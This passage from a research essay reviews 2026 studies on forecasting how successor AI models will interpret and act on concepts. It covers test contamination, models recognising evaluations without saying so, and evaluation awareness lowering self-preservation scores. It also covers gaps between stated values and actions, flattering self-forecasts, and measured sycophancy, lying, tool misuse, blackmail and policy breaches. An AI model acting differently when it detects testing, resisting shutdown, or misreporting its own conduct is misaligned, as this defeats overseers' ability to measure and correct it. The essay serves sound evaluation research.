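Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, asked models directly whether they recognised an experiment. Their platform has models play the participants in 12 classic studies and scores the results from 0 to 1, the estimated probability that the models' data and the human data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. Ten models averaged only 0.397, which is some evidence against wholesale copying of published results.

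To check for memorisation, Liu and colleagues chose one study that models reproduce well and one they reproduce badly. The first is the philosopher Joshua Knobe's story of a company chairman whose decision affects the environment as a side effect. When the side effect was harmful, 82% of people said he had caused it intentionally, but only 23% said so when it was beneficial. The second is a trust game, in which one player sends part of $10 to another, the experimenters triple the amount, and the receiver decides how much to return. Four models took each study three times in its original wording, in a paraphrase, and in a version that replaced names with generic descriptions.

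| Study | Original | Paraphrased | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairman story | 0.968 | 0.924 | 0.916 |
| Trust game | 0.352 | 0.321 | 0.345 |

The largest drop was 5.2 percentage points, so memory for the exact wording explains little of the performance. But the score is coarse, because a model's answers could shift a good deal and still support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists.

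Liu and colleagues then asked whether the models could name the source of each experiment. DeepSeek V3.2 identified the chairman story in every run and gpt-oss-120B in only 5%, yet both reproduced the human result almost perfectly. DeepSeek identified the trust game in 95% of runs and gpt-oss-120B in 65%, but both reproduced the human result badly. Liu and colleagues conclude that recognising a study is neither necessary nor sufficient for reproducing how people behaved in it.

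This conclusion rests on two models and two studies, and a model may recognise an experiment without naming its source. gpt-oss-120B may have learned the pattern from discussions that never mentioned Knobe. It may also have learned how people use "intentionally" from ordinary text, in which case its answer would reflect the concept itself and be more useful to a forecaster. In the trust game, recognition did not produce human-like answers, but it could still have affected the answers. A model that identifies the game might give the selfish answer from a game theory textbook. A more direct test would compare runs in which gpt-oss-120B named the game with runs in which it did not.

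Liu and colleagues also found that telling models to act as participants in a psychological study, without saying which one, did not consistently improve or worsen their match with people. This is relevant to the rule experiments of Nunes and colleagues, whose prompts also described the models as participants. The large effects in Bose's study came from naming the experiment, which a prompt about dogs in a restaurant does not do.

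In an earlier demonstration, *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the trolley problem and then an equivalent choice in a story about a crashing aeroplane. Qwen 2.5 72B intervened in every response about the trolley but only 46% of those about the aeroplane, while Aya-23's rate rose from 30% to 100%. Four models always intervened in both. Answers to the famous version can therefore be a poor guide to answers to an unfamiliar one, but the results don't show why, since the models' associations with aeroplanes could also have affected their answers.

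### Training away

New items normally protect a study from contamination, but *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes how they can fail to do so in tests of whether a model can work out what other people believe. Earlier models could predict that somebody who reads "chocolate" on an opaque bag of popcorn will expect chocolate, but they often made the same prediction when the bag was transparent. If a developer then trains the model on examples with transparent bags, the model will pass the test even if its general method has not changed.

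Hu and colleagues call this "training away". They compare it to a program that multiplies by looking up products in a table. After each mistake, the owner adds the right answer to the table, so the program's score keeps rising, but it never learns to multiply. Writing harder questions doesn't solve the problem, because the owner can add those answers too. Outsiders cannot easily detect this in a model they reach only through a company's service, since the company can update it without telling them.

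A developer could also train a model on the whole kind of problem a test covers, not just the items the model failed. Suppose a company generated 100,000 conflicts between the letter and purpose of rules and rewarded the answers that most people give. The model would do well even on conflicts that nobody had written down before. Its score would be accurate for such conflicts, but it would be poor evidence of how the model resolves fragmented concepts in general.

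Hu and colleagues recommend testing openly available models because a downloaded copy stays fixed. A finding about that copy will therefore still apply to it later, but the developer can still use the published test to train the next model.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

Current models are fairly good at distinguishing tests from ordinary use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, covering conversations and computer tasks, and asked several questions about where each came from. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and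 Google did better than that company's older ones.

These scores depend on how researchers ask the question and on which model wrote the real transcripts. Every judge rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote the real transcripts accounted for about 11% of the variation in their ratings. Li and colleagues also measured only what models can detect when prompted, and a model that can detect a test may never consider whether it is being tested unless asked.

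Anthropic's reports suggest that newer models often recognise when they are being tested. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic says that the model mentions being evaluated significantly more than earlier models did. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5 recognises evaluations at significant rates but does not always say so. A model's silence is therefore weak evidence that it mistook a test for real use. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes a similar finding about that model and predicts that later models will detect tests better but mention them less.

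It is less clear whether this awareness changes behaviour. Anthropic found apparently modest effects in Claude Opus 4.8 but called the trend worth watching. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites two studies that added or removed a model's reasoning about evaluation. In one, this changed how often the model acted covertly. In the other, it had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models, which is encouraging for studies that record only answers.

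In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers altered the internal activity of Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B to make it more or less aware of being tested. Increasing this awareness cut its self-preservation score from 56.7% to 39.9%, while decreasing it barely changed the score. The model had rarely mentioned tests to begin with, so there may have been little awareness to remove.

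Even a stable effect of this size could create a false trend between generations. Suppose every generation scores 56.7% on self-preservation when it takes a question to be real and 39.9% when it takes it to be a test. A generation that detects 10% of tests would average about 55%, and one that detects 90% would average about 42%. Self-preservation would appear to fall between the two, although behaviour in real use had not changed. The same false trend could appear in studies of how models apply rules.

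### When the studies become training data

A successor's training data will probably include today's scenarios, the answers today's models gave, and arguments about whether those answers were right. If the successor gives the same answers, it may be applying its own understanding of the concepts or repeating answers from its training data.

A simple calculation shows why agreement between generations can't settle the matter. Let c be the share of cases in which the successor copies the recorded answer, and a the rate at which it would agree with today's models if it interpreted a case afresh. The agreement that a researcher observes is then

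c + (1 − c) × a.

The successor could reach 90% agreement without copying any answers (c = 0, a = 0.9), or by copying 80% of them and matching half of the rest (c = 0.8, a = 0.5).

A forecast about the published cases could still come true through copying. If today's models refuse to delete one of two copies and a successor learns to give that answer, the forecast will be correct. But the agreement would be little evidence of how the successor would interpret a different concept, or what it would do with an unpublished case.

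Developers could remove the studies from a successor's training text, but the successor could still learn their content indirectly. Earlier models will produce much of its training material, and they may repeat answers and arguments they learned from the same studies. General knowledge of testing may also affect how a successor behaves. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2026 finding that models trained on information about evaluations may behave more safely in them without ever mentioning that they are being evaluated.

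### Keeping some cases out of the record

The simplest control is to write cases, record how today's models answer them, and keep both private until a successor can be tested. Agreement on these cases gives an estimate of a. If the successor agreed with today's models on 90% of published cases and 70% of unpublished ones, the estimate of c would be (0.9 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7), or about 67%. This assumes the two sets are equally difficult, which is hard to ensure, as the matched cases of Nunes and colleagues showed.

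Test cases are hard to keep private, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer, and other researchers can't check a result without seeing them. New material therefore tends to become public soon after its first use. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPT*, avoided contaminated personality tests by creating 28 ambiguous scenes, 13 inkblots and 97 unfinished sentences, and then put them all online. Only models trained after that could have memorised them. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* calls its dilemmas novel, although it took them from MoralChoice, an existing dataset.

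Dated test sets are designed on the assumption that cases will leak into training data. Researchers would write a new batch every year and give every batch to every model. If a model agreed with its predecessors on older batches but much less on those written after its training data ended, copying would be a likely explanation. The comparison fails if later batches are harder, or if the developer has kept updating the model after the stated end of its training data. Models could also still recognise the paradigm in new cases, since a conflict between letter and purpose written next year will have the same structure as Fuller's army truck example. The model trained only on text up to 1913 has not seen the modern debate, but it is much weaker than current models.

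A test set in an invented world could remove familiar subject matter as well as familiar wording. Suppose that villagers keep objects called tolms, which have always both hummed and glowed, and that village law forbids anyone to "end a tolm". A traveller then discovers how to stop the humming while the glow continues. A model asked whether this breaks the law has no published arguments about tolms to repeat. It could treat the humming or the glow as decisive, require both to stop, or suggest asking the village council. A researcher could vary which feature disappears to find out which resolution the model uses. The researcher could also falsely label the story as a well-known experiment to see whether the label changes the answer.

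A capable model might still recognise a puzzle about identity, much as gpt-oss-120B may have recognised the structure of a framing experiment. The case also contains only a distinction that a human could invent. And as with Bose's invented quantities, the model knows only the description it is given of tolms, whereas its reading of "person" draws on everything it has learned about people, including why their deaths matter.

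## Comparisons of what models say with what they do

When a model is tested on an unfamiliar concept, such as a tolm, it can only write an answer about it. A successor that runs servers or hospitals will apply its concepts through its actions, often without anyone asking what they mean. Researchers use the word "behaviour" for at least four kinds of response, and a model that is consistent within each kind can still be inconsistent across them.

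| Kind of response | The copied person | The model's response |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying a case | Is each running copy a person? | Yes |
| Forecasting its own conduct | In how many of 100 such cases would you delete a copy? | None |
| Choosing in a described scenario | You manage a full server. Do you delete the second copy or ask the operator? | Ask the operator |
| Acting with tools | An instruction to free 200 gigabytes, and a command that deletes things | Deletes the second copy |

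These responses are invented, but a model could give all four without any apparent conflict. Suppose that while managing the server, it lists the largest items and finds two processes started from the same file. It marks the newer one as a duplicate and deletes it. The three written questions prompt the model to consider what counts as a person, but nothing in this task does, because the word "person" doesn't appear in the listing.

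The model might also have treated a life, during the task, as ending only when the last copy is deleted, or put the task ahead of the rule. Each explanation fits the deletion, but they predict different behavior in successors. A more observant successor would stop deleting copies by oversight, but it would keep deleting them if it interpreted the rule as allowing this.

### Stated principles and described choices

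Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied the distinction to language models. They wrote 23 questions about general principles, each with several concrete variants, and put them to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Let a be the share of answers to ten paraphrases of a general question that endorse a principle, and b the share of concrete choices that fit it. The deviation is then

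D = |b − a|.

It averaged 0.371 for GPT and 0.355 for Gemini. Gu and colleagues left Claude out because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, even though the prompts required a choice.

Chance accounts for some of this. Even if a model endorsed a principle half the time in both settings, the average deviation would be about 0.18 with each share estimated from ten independent answers.

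A larger problem is deciding what a model's statement commits it to. GPT agreed that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a driverless car away from five pedestrians if the car would hit one other person, but not if it would hit two. Gu and colleagues count the refusal as a deviation from utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most good, but GPT had agreed only to trade one life for five. The same mistake is easy to make with the copied person, because a model's promise never to end a person's life doesn't specify what the model counts as a person's life.

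In another example, which is harder to dismiss, GPT played a man called Peter and chose the more attractive of two possible partners. When the researchers changed Peter to Kate and swapped the sexes of the partners, it chose the one with the higher income. Its justification for this choice was about compatibility and did not mention the change of sex.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, made a similar comparison on a much larger scale. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. Two models wrote possible actions for each, expressing ten basic values from a well-known psychological theory, such as security, tradition and benevolence. This produced 15,000 questions with four actions to choose from. Ten models answered the questions and filled in a standard questionnaire about their values, though one model answered only a tenth of the questions. Fifty-five people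 also did both, each answering about 110 of the questions, and the analysis covers the 47 who passed the attention checks.

Each model and person then had two scores on each of ten values, one for what they claimed and one for what their choices expressed. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, which Huang and colleagues call a knowledge-action gap. But a correlation across ten values is imprecise, so the usual 95% interval around 0.32 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. Testing ten models hardly narrows that interval if the models all answer alike.

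In the advice questions, the answers of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or more, whether their developers were American or Chinese, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The models may agree because they recognise sensible advice. In one question, a separated parent learns that their three-year-old son is about to visit the other parent's new partner. The options include insisting on being consulted about all future plans, and proposing a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed. Most advisers would probably suggest the meeting, whatever their values. If many questions are like this, the models' choices are weak evidence of which values they hold. A shared sense of what advice is sensible would also explain why the average choices of models and people correlated at 0.99.

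In a second experiment, four models had to pick the action that best matched a named value, and they were right 88.7% of the time. Their accuracy fell when the prompt told them to act as someone who strongly held that value. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell the most, by 3.9% on average and 6.6% for achievement. Huang and colleagues interpret the drop as resistance to role-play. The drop might equally be a sign of good role-play, since a person who values achievement also cares about other things and won't always choose the most ambitious option.

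### How the gap depends on the permitted answers

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked whether the gap between what models say and what they do comes from the models or from how researchers measure it. They had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time, and respond to 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must choose between two actions that express different values. Each set of answers gave a ranking of the 16 values, and a rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. The models had to pick a side in the forced version but could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the expanded version, and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking.

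| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Expanded | Forced | Generally much higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Expanded | Expanded | Near zero or negative for many models |

A researcher could therefore report that Llama's choices conflict with its stated values or that they mostly match, depending on which answers it was allowed to give. Forcing a model to choose between two values it ranks equally adds a nearly random result to its ranking. Removing those results leaves only the comparisons where the model has a firm preference, but it can remove many of the pairs. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, and even the model that gave the fewest neutral answers gave them in 48% of the abstract comparisons, which would leave about 62 pairs. Some models chose "depends"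 or "equal preference" almost every time. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, so few firm choices remained that the rankings meant little.

The format also changed the apparent trend across models. When models could give neutral answers only in the abstract comparisons, the two rankings matched more closely in more capable models (a rank correlation of 0.58 across 16 models). When neutral answers were never allowed, capability was not significantly related to how closely the rankings matched, and the estimated correlation was slightly negative.

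Mahajan and colleagues then put each model's stated ranking into its standing instructions and ran the dilemmas again. The match between ranking and choices improved for a few models and got worse for many, including all the Claude models. Telling a system to follow its stated values is therefore not a reliable way to make its choices match them.

Leaving out neutral answers is reasonable when ranking values, but for a concept that has split, it discards much of what a forecaster wants to know. "Depends" may correctly reflect that "a person's life" does not settle the case of the copied person, or it may indicate that the model would ask someone. Giving that answer to a hypothetical question also has no practical consequences, whereas an agent that stops to ask leaves the disk full and the task unfinished, so it may ask less often than its answers suggest.

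### Making models carry out their choices

Gu and colleagues called the choices in their concrete cases revealed preferences, although the car and the danger were imaginary. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that such a choice is as hypothetical as the general question. In their own study, 20 models from ten companies had to do the tasks they chose. Each model named its choice on the first line of its reply and then had to start work.

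In the first experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They were more likely to pick the shorter version when the task was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. In the second, they chose which of two questions to answer. The questions came from a set of 180 posted on Quora and 20 designed to draw out what models write when left to themselves. In the third, they chose between professional tasks from nine sectors of the economy. The researchers cut the work off after 300 tokens, which the models could not know in advance.

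Nearly all the models preferred questions that resembled their own free writing, followed by requests to explain a concept. They avoided product recommendations, ethical judgements and questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Having an unwelcome honest answer lowered a question's score by 310 points on the researchers' scale, which means a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time.

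Agreement between the models was weaker in the settings closer to independent work. The median rank correlation between two models was about 0.79 for types of question, but between 0.5 and 0.6 for the professional sectors, where some pairs did not agree at all. When the models could write about anything, 84% of their essays were contemplative, often on memory or attention. But when they had free time with a command line and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. These are different measures, so the decline in agreement is only suggestive, but models that give the same answers may not act alike.

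The stakes in these experiments were low, since the model only had to write one text instead of another and nothing happened to anyone else. They also recorded only choices, so they can't show how far those choices differ from what the models would have said. The aversion to ethical judgements still matters for hard-case studies, which consist almost entirely of requests for them. A model that avoids such questions when it has the choice may seldom raise them while managing a server.

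Whether stated preferences affect how hard a model works is unclear. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), by Zhou and Ackerman, had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. One ranking per model and topic predicted 94.4% of the choices it had not been fitted to. But according to Wang and colleagues, using those preferences as incentives did not reliably improve the models' work. *Value Leakage* (2026), however, reports that when a task earned a donation, models' persistence depended on who would receive the donation.

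*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to preference questions with their choices in strategic games. The answers suggested that the models cared about other people and the environment, but in the games they favoured their own payoff more than those answers implied. Choices in one game did help predict choices in another.

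### Asking models to forecast their own conduct

The simplest way to find out what a model would do is to ask it. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well this works on 12 model configurations. Six were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. They measured what the models did in nine evaluations, including tests of demographic bias, lying under pressure, tool misuse and breaches of an airline's rules.

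Each evaluation has several conditions, and the model has to predict how its behavior will vary between them. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition is an academic subject. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions on that subject, and after each answer a user insists that a different option is correct. The measured rate is the share of its correct answers that the model then abandons. The model separately forecasts how often it would give way, and the score is the correlation between the forecast and measured rates across subjects. Llama 3.3 70B forecast 0% for every subject, which scores zero because a constant forecast doesn't distinguish the subjects where the model is more likely to give way.

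The table gives the average scores. The last column converts each correlation into the chance of picking the higher of two rates (50% by random guessing), assuming that the rates and forecasts roughly follow a bell curve.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with measured conduct | Chance of ordering two conditions correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own forecast from a description | 0.04 | 51% |
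| Its forecast about capable AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 55% |
| Its own forecast after seeing its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | 56% |
| Its own forecast after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 | 58% |
| Its forecast about AI agents in general, after seeing the exact items | 0.28 | 59% |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, after seeing the exact items | 0.35 | 61% |
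| Other models' measured conduct | 0.53 | 68% |

The comparisons give reason to doubt that the 0.24 reflects self-knowledge. Models did at least as well when asked about AI agents in general, and other models' forecasts about themselves predicted a model's conduct better than its own did. Blandfort and Pawar also found that models' answers correlated almost as strongly with other models' conduct (0.25) as with their own (0.27). The answers seem to express a general idea of how AI assistants behave, which the models probably learned from text about such assistants.

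A model given its own record predicted its conduct no better than a separate model did. Forecasts that Claude Sonnet 4 made from the same record correlated at 0.28 with the first model's conduct, compared with 0.19 for the first model's own forecasts. Training four models on their measured conduct taught them to predict some of it, but also changed that conduct, so their forecasts partly described how they behaved before training. The frontier models predicted their own conduct no better than smaller models did, though the data cannot rule out a small advantage.

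Blandfort and Pawar recorded 13 predictions before scoring the final test. Nine were right, one was partly right and three were wrong. The wrong predictions don't affect the main comparison between questions about the model and questions about AI agents in general.

The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, forecasts from a description were 15 percentage points lower when the question was about the model than about AI agents in general. Describing the conduct more explicitly could increase this bias. One Gemini model forecast that it would pick a highly rewarded option 75% of the time, but forecast zero once the prompt explained that this meant choosing a wrong answer for points. A model asked whether it would kill one of two persons is therefore likely to deny it, so asking how often AI agents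 remove duplicate processes might be more informative.

The scoring method makes self-forecasts look slightly worse than they are. In the evaluation of tool misuse, every model forecast that it would never misuse a tool. Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning and both versions of GPT-5.5 were right, as they never did so in the final test. Blandfort and Pawar had to exclude these three entries because a correlation can't be calculated for behavior that never varies. But the other nine entries made the same forecast and did misuse tools, so the forecast didn't distinguish the two groups.

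The earlier illustration of the whole chain assumed a 20% chance that the step from answers to actions would reverse a finding. That looks too low for forecasts that rely on a model's account of itself. Even after seeing the exact items, models would put two conditions in the wrong order about 42% of the time. Using 42% instead would lower the chance of a correct prediction in the illustration from 58% to 52%.

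### Predicting one model from the conduct of others

Blandfort and Pawar made the best forecasts in the table by averaging the other models' measured rates for each condition, without asking the model being forecast anything. Someone forecasting a successor is in a similar position, because they can measure existing systems but not the successor. The correlation of 0.53 directly estimates how well the measured behavior of some systems predicts that of another, and it varied greatly between evaluations.

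| Evaluation | What the conditions are | Conditions in the final test | Correlation with other models' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a wrong answer for points | Academic subjects | 23 | 0.89 |
| Knowledge | Academic subjects | 23 | 0.83 |
| Lying under pressure | Topics and styles of pressure | 9 | 0.73 |
| Giving way to a user | Academic subjects | 23 | 0.67 |
| Misusing tools under pressure | Tasks | 10 | 0.46 |
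| Handing an airline customer to a human | Customer requests | 7 | 0.38 |
| Demographic bias | Decisions and groups of applicants | 33 | 0.31 |
| Blackmail, leaks and letting someone die | Goals and threats | 24 | 0.30 |
| Breaking airline policy | Customer requests | 7 | −0.09 |

To see how much of the variation is particular to one model, Blandfort and Pawar compare the correlation r with its ceiling c, the highest value that a perfect forecast could reach given the noise in the measurements:

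model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)².

If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 56%. The estimates were about 4% for knowledge, 10% for choosing wrong answers to earn points, and 97% for breaking airline policy.

The subject-based evaluations probably have high correlations because the models learned from similar text and the same subjects are hard for them. A model that is unsure about chemistry is more likely to defer to a user about it. In the airline evaluation, the conditions are different kinds of customer request, and each company's post-training may make its models firm about some requests and lenient about others. But the final correlation of −0.09 is weak evidence that models have no shared pattern across these requests, because there were only seven conditions and the correlation was 0.32 in the development data, which the researchers used to choose their settings.

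A successor's use of "person" could resemble the results at either end of the table. Models learn the word from much the same text, which makes shared behaviour more likely. But most of the evaluations that involve tools or pressure to break a rule are in the lower half, and models in Wang and colleagues' experiments also differed more once they had tools. Models that agree on how to classify the copied person may therefore still do different things with the copies.

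A correlation also measures only whether the forecast gets the order right. Suppose today's models delete a copy in 10%, 20% and 30% of runs in three situations, and a successor does so in 60%, 70% and 80%. The correlation would be perfect, but every forecast would be 50 percentage points too low. In the study, forecasts based on other models' behavior missed the true rate by 18 points on average. The overestimates and underestimates almost cancelled out, but this was nearly guaranteed because each model was predicted in turn from the others. The errors would not cancel for a successor that differed from all earlier models in the same direction.

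The figure of 0.53 is probably also optimistic for successors, because the 12 entries date from the same period and the researchers measured them all under the same conditions. Nobody can measure today's models in a situation that depends on a distinction only the successor has drawn.

### Testing action on a concept that has split

None of these experiments tests how a model acts on an extended concept. The airline evaluation comes closest. It gives the model a written policy of about 1,300 words and tools that change a reservation database, and simulated customers keep demanding things the policy forbids. The software doesn't block forbidden changes, so the model can make them. But because the policy clearly forbids the requests, a breach shows only that the model gave in, not how it interprets an unclear term. The study by Hao and Ho did change how models understood "I", but it recorded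 only stated choices.

The same airline episodes also measured how often models handed the customer to a human, a practical form of asking someone. The rates that models forecast from a description were on average 38 points lower than their actual rates. A model's statement that it would decide for itself is therefore weak evidence that it will.

Incident reports from 2026 describe AI agents going beyond what their operators had authorised. The incidents alone cannot show whether an agent misread its limits or disregarded them, because either would lead to the same act.

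To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to run several versions of the same task, changing one thing each time. In the case of the copied person, the agent could manage a simulated server with a nearly full disk, under the standing rule "do not end a person's life". It would have commands to inspect, pause, archive and delete items, and a way to contact the operator. The researcher would instruct it only to free 200 gigabytes.

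| Change to the task | If deletions of the copy fall, the likely explanation is that the agent had |
|---|---|
| The rule says that "person" includes every running copy | Read "person" more narrowly |
| The server's records state plainly that the process is a copied person | Not realised what it was deleting |
| The instructions tell the agent to check each deletion against its rules | Not considered whether the rule applied |
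| The server has plenty of old files to delete instead | Put the task before the rule |

Suppose the agent deletes the copy in 40% of runs of the basic version and 5% of runs when the rule mentions copies. Then its reading of "person" probably caused most of the deletions. If the second figure were 38%, clearer wording would have made little difference, and the researcher would look for another explanation in the other versions. The researcher would need about 80 runs of each version to reliably detect a fall from 40% to 20%.

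Like written verdicts, the deletions alone would not show which resolution the agent used. The researcher could therefore add a task in which the agent can free space by erasing a person's memories and character while the process keeps running.

The researcher should ask the agent to classify the case and predict its own behavior in separate runs, since Gu and colleagues found that models tend to give answers consistent with their earlier ones in the same conversation. The agent may also treat a server that happens to hold two copies of a person as a test, so a version with tolms instead of persons would be a useful check.

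Researchers need to measure contacting the operator separately, because an agent that asks may get no reply for hours while the disk fills up. A written scenario ends when the model answers "ask the operator", but in a test with tools, the researcher can leave the message unanswered and record how long the agent waits before it deletes the copy.

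## How interpretive behaviour changes between model generations

A test of how an agent treats the copied person measures only the model tested, but the forecast is about its successors, which nobody can test yet. For now, we can only use past releases to check how well an earlier model predicts a later one. For example, someone who studied GPT-4o in 2024 could have used it to forecast how GPT-5 would answer, and we can now check forecasts like that.

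Few published comparisons of model generations include hard cases. In the rule experiments by Nunes and colleagues, a rule's letter and purpose affected the ratings of both old and new models, but the effects of the reminders about time did not carry over to the new models. The larger comparisons measure bias, flattery and general values, so they are better evidence of how much models change between releases than of how their interpretations change.

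### Forecasting scores from earlier releases

Organisations often assume that a safety score measured on one release still holds for the next release in the same product line. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on three successive releases from each of four lines of small open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). All 12 models answered the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, in three wordings. Two benchmarks cover social stereotypes, and the others cover common misconceptions, toxic statements, and requests that sound dangerous but may not be.

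Four model lines, each with two steps between releases and tested on five benchmarks, gave 40 changes in score. The average change, up or down, was 8.00 percentage points, and nineteen of the changes were decreases. If each line's underlying accuracy had stayed the same, chance variation in the number of right answers would have produced an average change of about 2.22 points. Changes between models with the same number of parameters were nearly as large, at 7.68 points, so growth in model size does not explain the result.

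The 2.22 figure is only a rough benchmark, because its calculation assumes that all the answers are independent, although every model saw the same questions. Also, one of the eight steps, between the last two Yi models, is hardly a change of generation. The two models came out together and differ most clearly in size, yet their scores differ by 8.9 points on average.

The published scores allow a small back-test, a check of a forecasting method against past data. The table shows how far off four simple rules would have been in predicting the scores of the third releases from only those of the first two.

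| Forecast for the third release | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The average of all four lines' second releases | 6.8 |
| The same score as the line's second release | 8.6 |
| The average of the line's own first two releases | 9.3 |
| The line's latest change, repeated | 11.5 |

The average of all four lines did best, which fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that other models' behaviour best predicted a model's own. But these are only 20 forecasts, and without Qwen the top two rules perform about equally, at 7.7 and 7.5 points. Some lines' second releases came out after other lines' third releases, so nobody could have made all of these forecasts in time. Repeating the latest change did badly largely because of Qwen, whose score on one stereotype benchmark rose by 24 points and then fell by 22.

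Errors also grow with the number of releases a forecast spans. Scores changed by an average of 10.8 points between the first and third releases. This is close to the roughly 11.3 points (8.0 × √2) that two unrelated changes of 8.0 points would typically produce, and well below the 16 points that two such changes in the same direction would produce. If later changes were also unrelated, a forecast five releases ahead would miss by about 18 points (8.0 × √5).

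These figures are only indirect evidence of how models interpret hard cases. All five benchmarks have an answer key, so a model's score can change because it became more capable or had trouble with the answer format, even if it interprets terms the same way. The benchmark of dangerous-sounding requests comes closest to testing interpretation, since a model that read "kill" too literally might refuse to explain how to kill a computer process.

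### What stays with the developer

If models from one company resembled each other across generations, a forecaster could use the company's record even when individual scores fluctuate. In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, Bosnjakovic (2026) compared 18 models from six developers on 18 measures. Each test item was a short passage with a blank and five possible completions, ranked from 1 to 5 on some tendency. On 14 of the measures, one end of the scale was a defect, such as overconfidence or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The other four measured leanings with no right answer, such as a model's attitude to existing institutions.

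Newer generations scored lower on the defects in 26 of 30 comparisons. Across smaller updates, the newer model scored lower in 12 of 22 comparisons, about what chance would give. But the 30 comparisons between generations come from only four pairs of models, so they are far from independent. In one of those pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5, the newer model is also from a smaller class.

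The developers came out in a similar order on most of the defects. Anthropic ranked first or second of five on 13 of the 14 measures, and Meta ranked last on 10. Bosnjakovic summarises the agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when there is no overall agreement between the rankings and 1 when they are identical. Its value was 0.527. For m rankings, W converts to an average correlation between pairs of rankings:

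(m × W − 1) / (m − 1) = (14 × 0.527 − 1) / 13 ≈ 0.49.

The agreement is moderate, and some of it comes from overlap between the measures. Five of the 14 are forms of sycophancy, and two others are one measure scored in opposite directions. Meta's position also depends heavily on one small, 8-billion-parameter model.

The order of developers was consistent across measures, but this does not establish that it holds over time. Bosnjakovic tested each model once on each measure, in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's oldest model deferred to authority less than most other developers' newest models did, which hints at persistence. Fan and colleagues compared orderings over time and found almost no persistence. The model line with the top score changed in nine of ten cases, though with only four lines their test could easily have missed a weak pattern.

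On the leanings with no right answer, the developers' order was not consistent even across measures. The three measures with complete data gave a W of 0.289, which converts to an average correlation of about −0.07. Three measures are too few to rule out a pattern, but the contrast with the defects matters because the case of the copied person is much more like these leanings. Developers all have reasons to remove flattery, and some have got further than others. They have no similar agreement about whether one of two copies is a person's life, so a developer's rank on sycophancy would be little help in predicting how its next model will read the phrase.

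### Tighter values around a moving centre

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 106 models 150,000 queries each, using questions from an international survey of people's values. They placed the answers in a space of ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, so that each model appears as a cloud of points. The clouds become denser from GPT-2 to GPT-4o to GPT-5, and across generations of Qwen and Llama. Zhang and colleagues conclude that successive generations settle on a narrower set of values.

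Their evidence for this tightening is mainly a set of plots, but their own table shows the spread widening across the later GPT models, from 0.099 for GPT-3.5 to 0.116 for GPT-4o and 0.150 for GPT-5. Much of the change visible in the plots may come from starting the series with GPT-2, a 2019 model that was not trained to act as an assistant.

Even if models really were becoming more consistent, that would not make the next one easier to predict from its predecessor. Zhang and colleagues also report that the average answer shifts between successive releases. Suppose one generation permits deleting a copy in 40% to 60% of wordings, depending on the situation described, and the next permits it in 88% to 92%. A few tests would describe the later model well because it is more consistent, but the earlier model would still have been a bad guide to it.

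Some features did persist across generations. Stimulation, the value placed on novelty and excitement, ranks first in all six GPT models in the table, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. But it also ranks first for DeepSeek and Kimi, so it seems more like a general feature of current models than one specific to a developer. Rating a value in a survey is also very different from deciding how it applies to a case. Two models could both rate benevolence highly but disagree about whether it is owed to each copy.

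### Trends that held and a trend that broke

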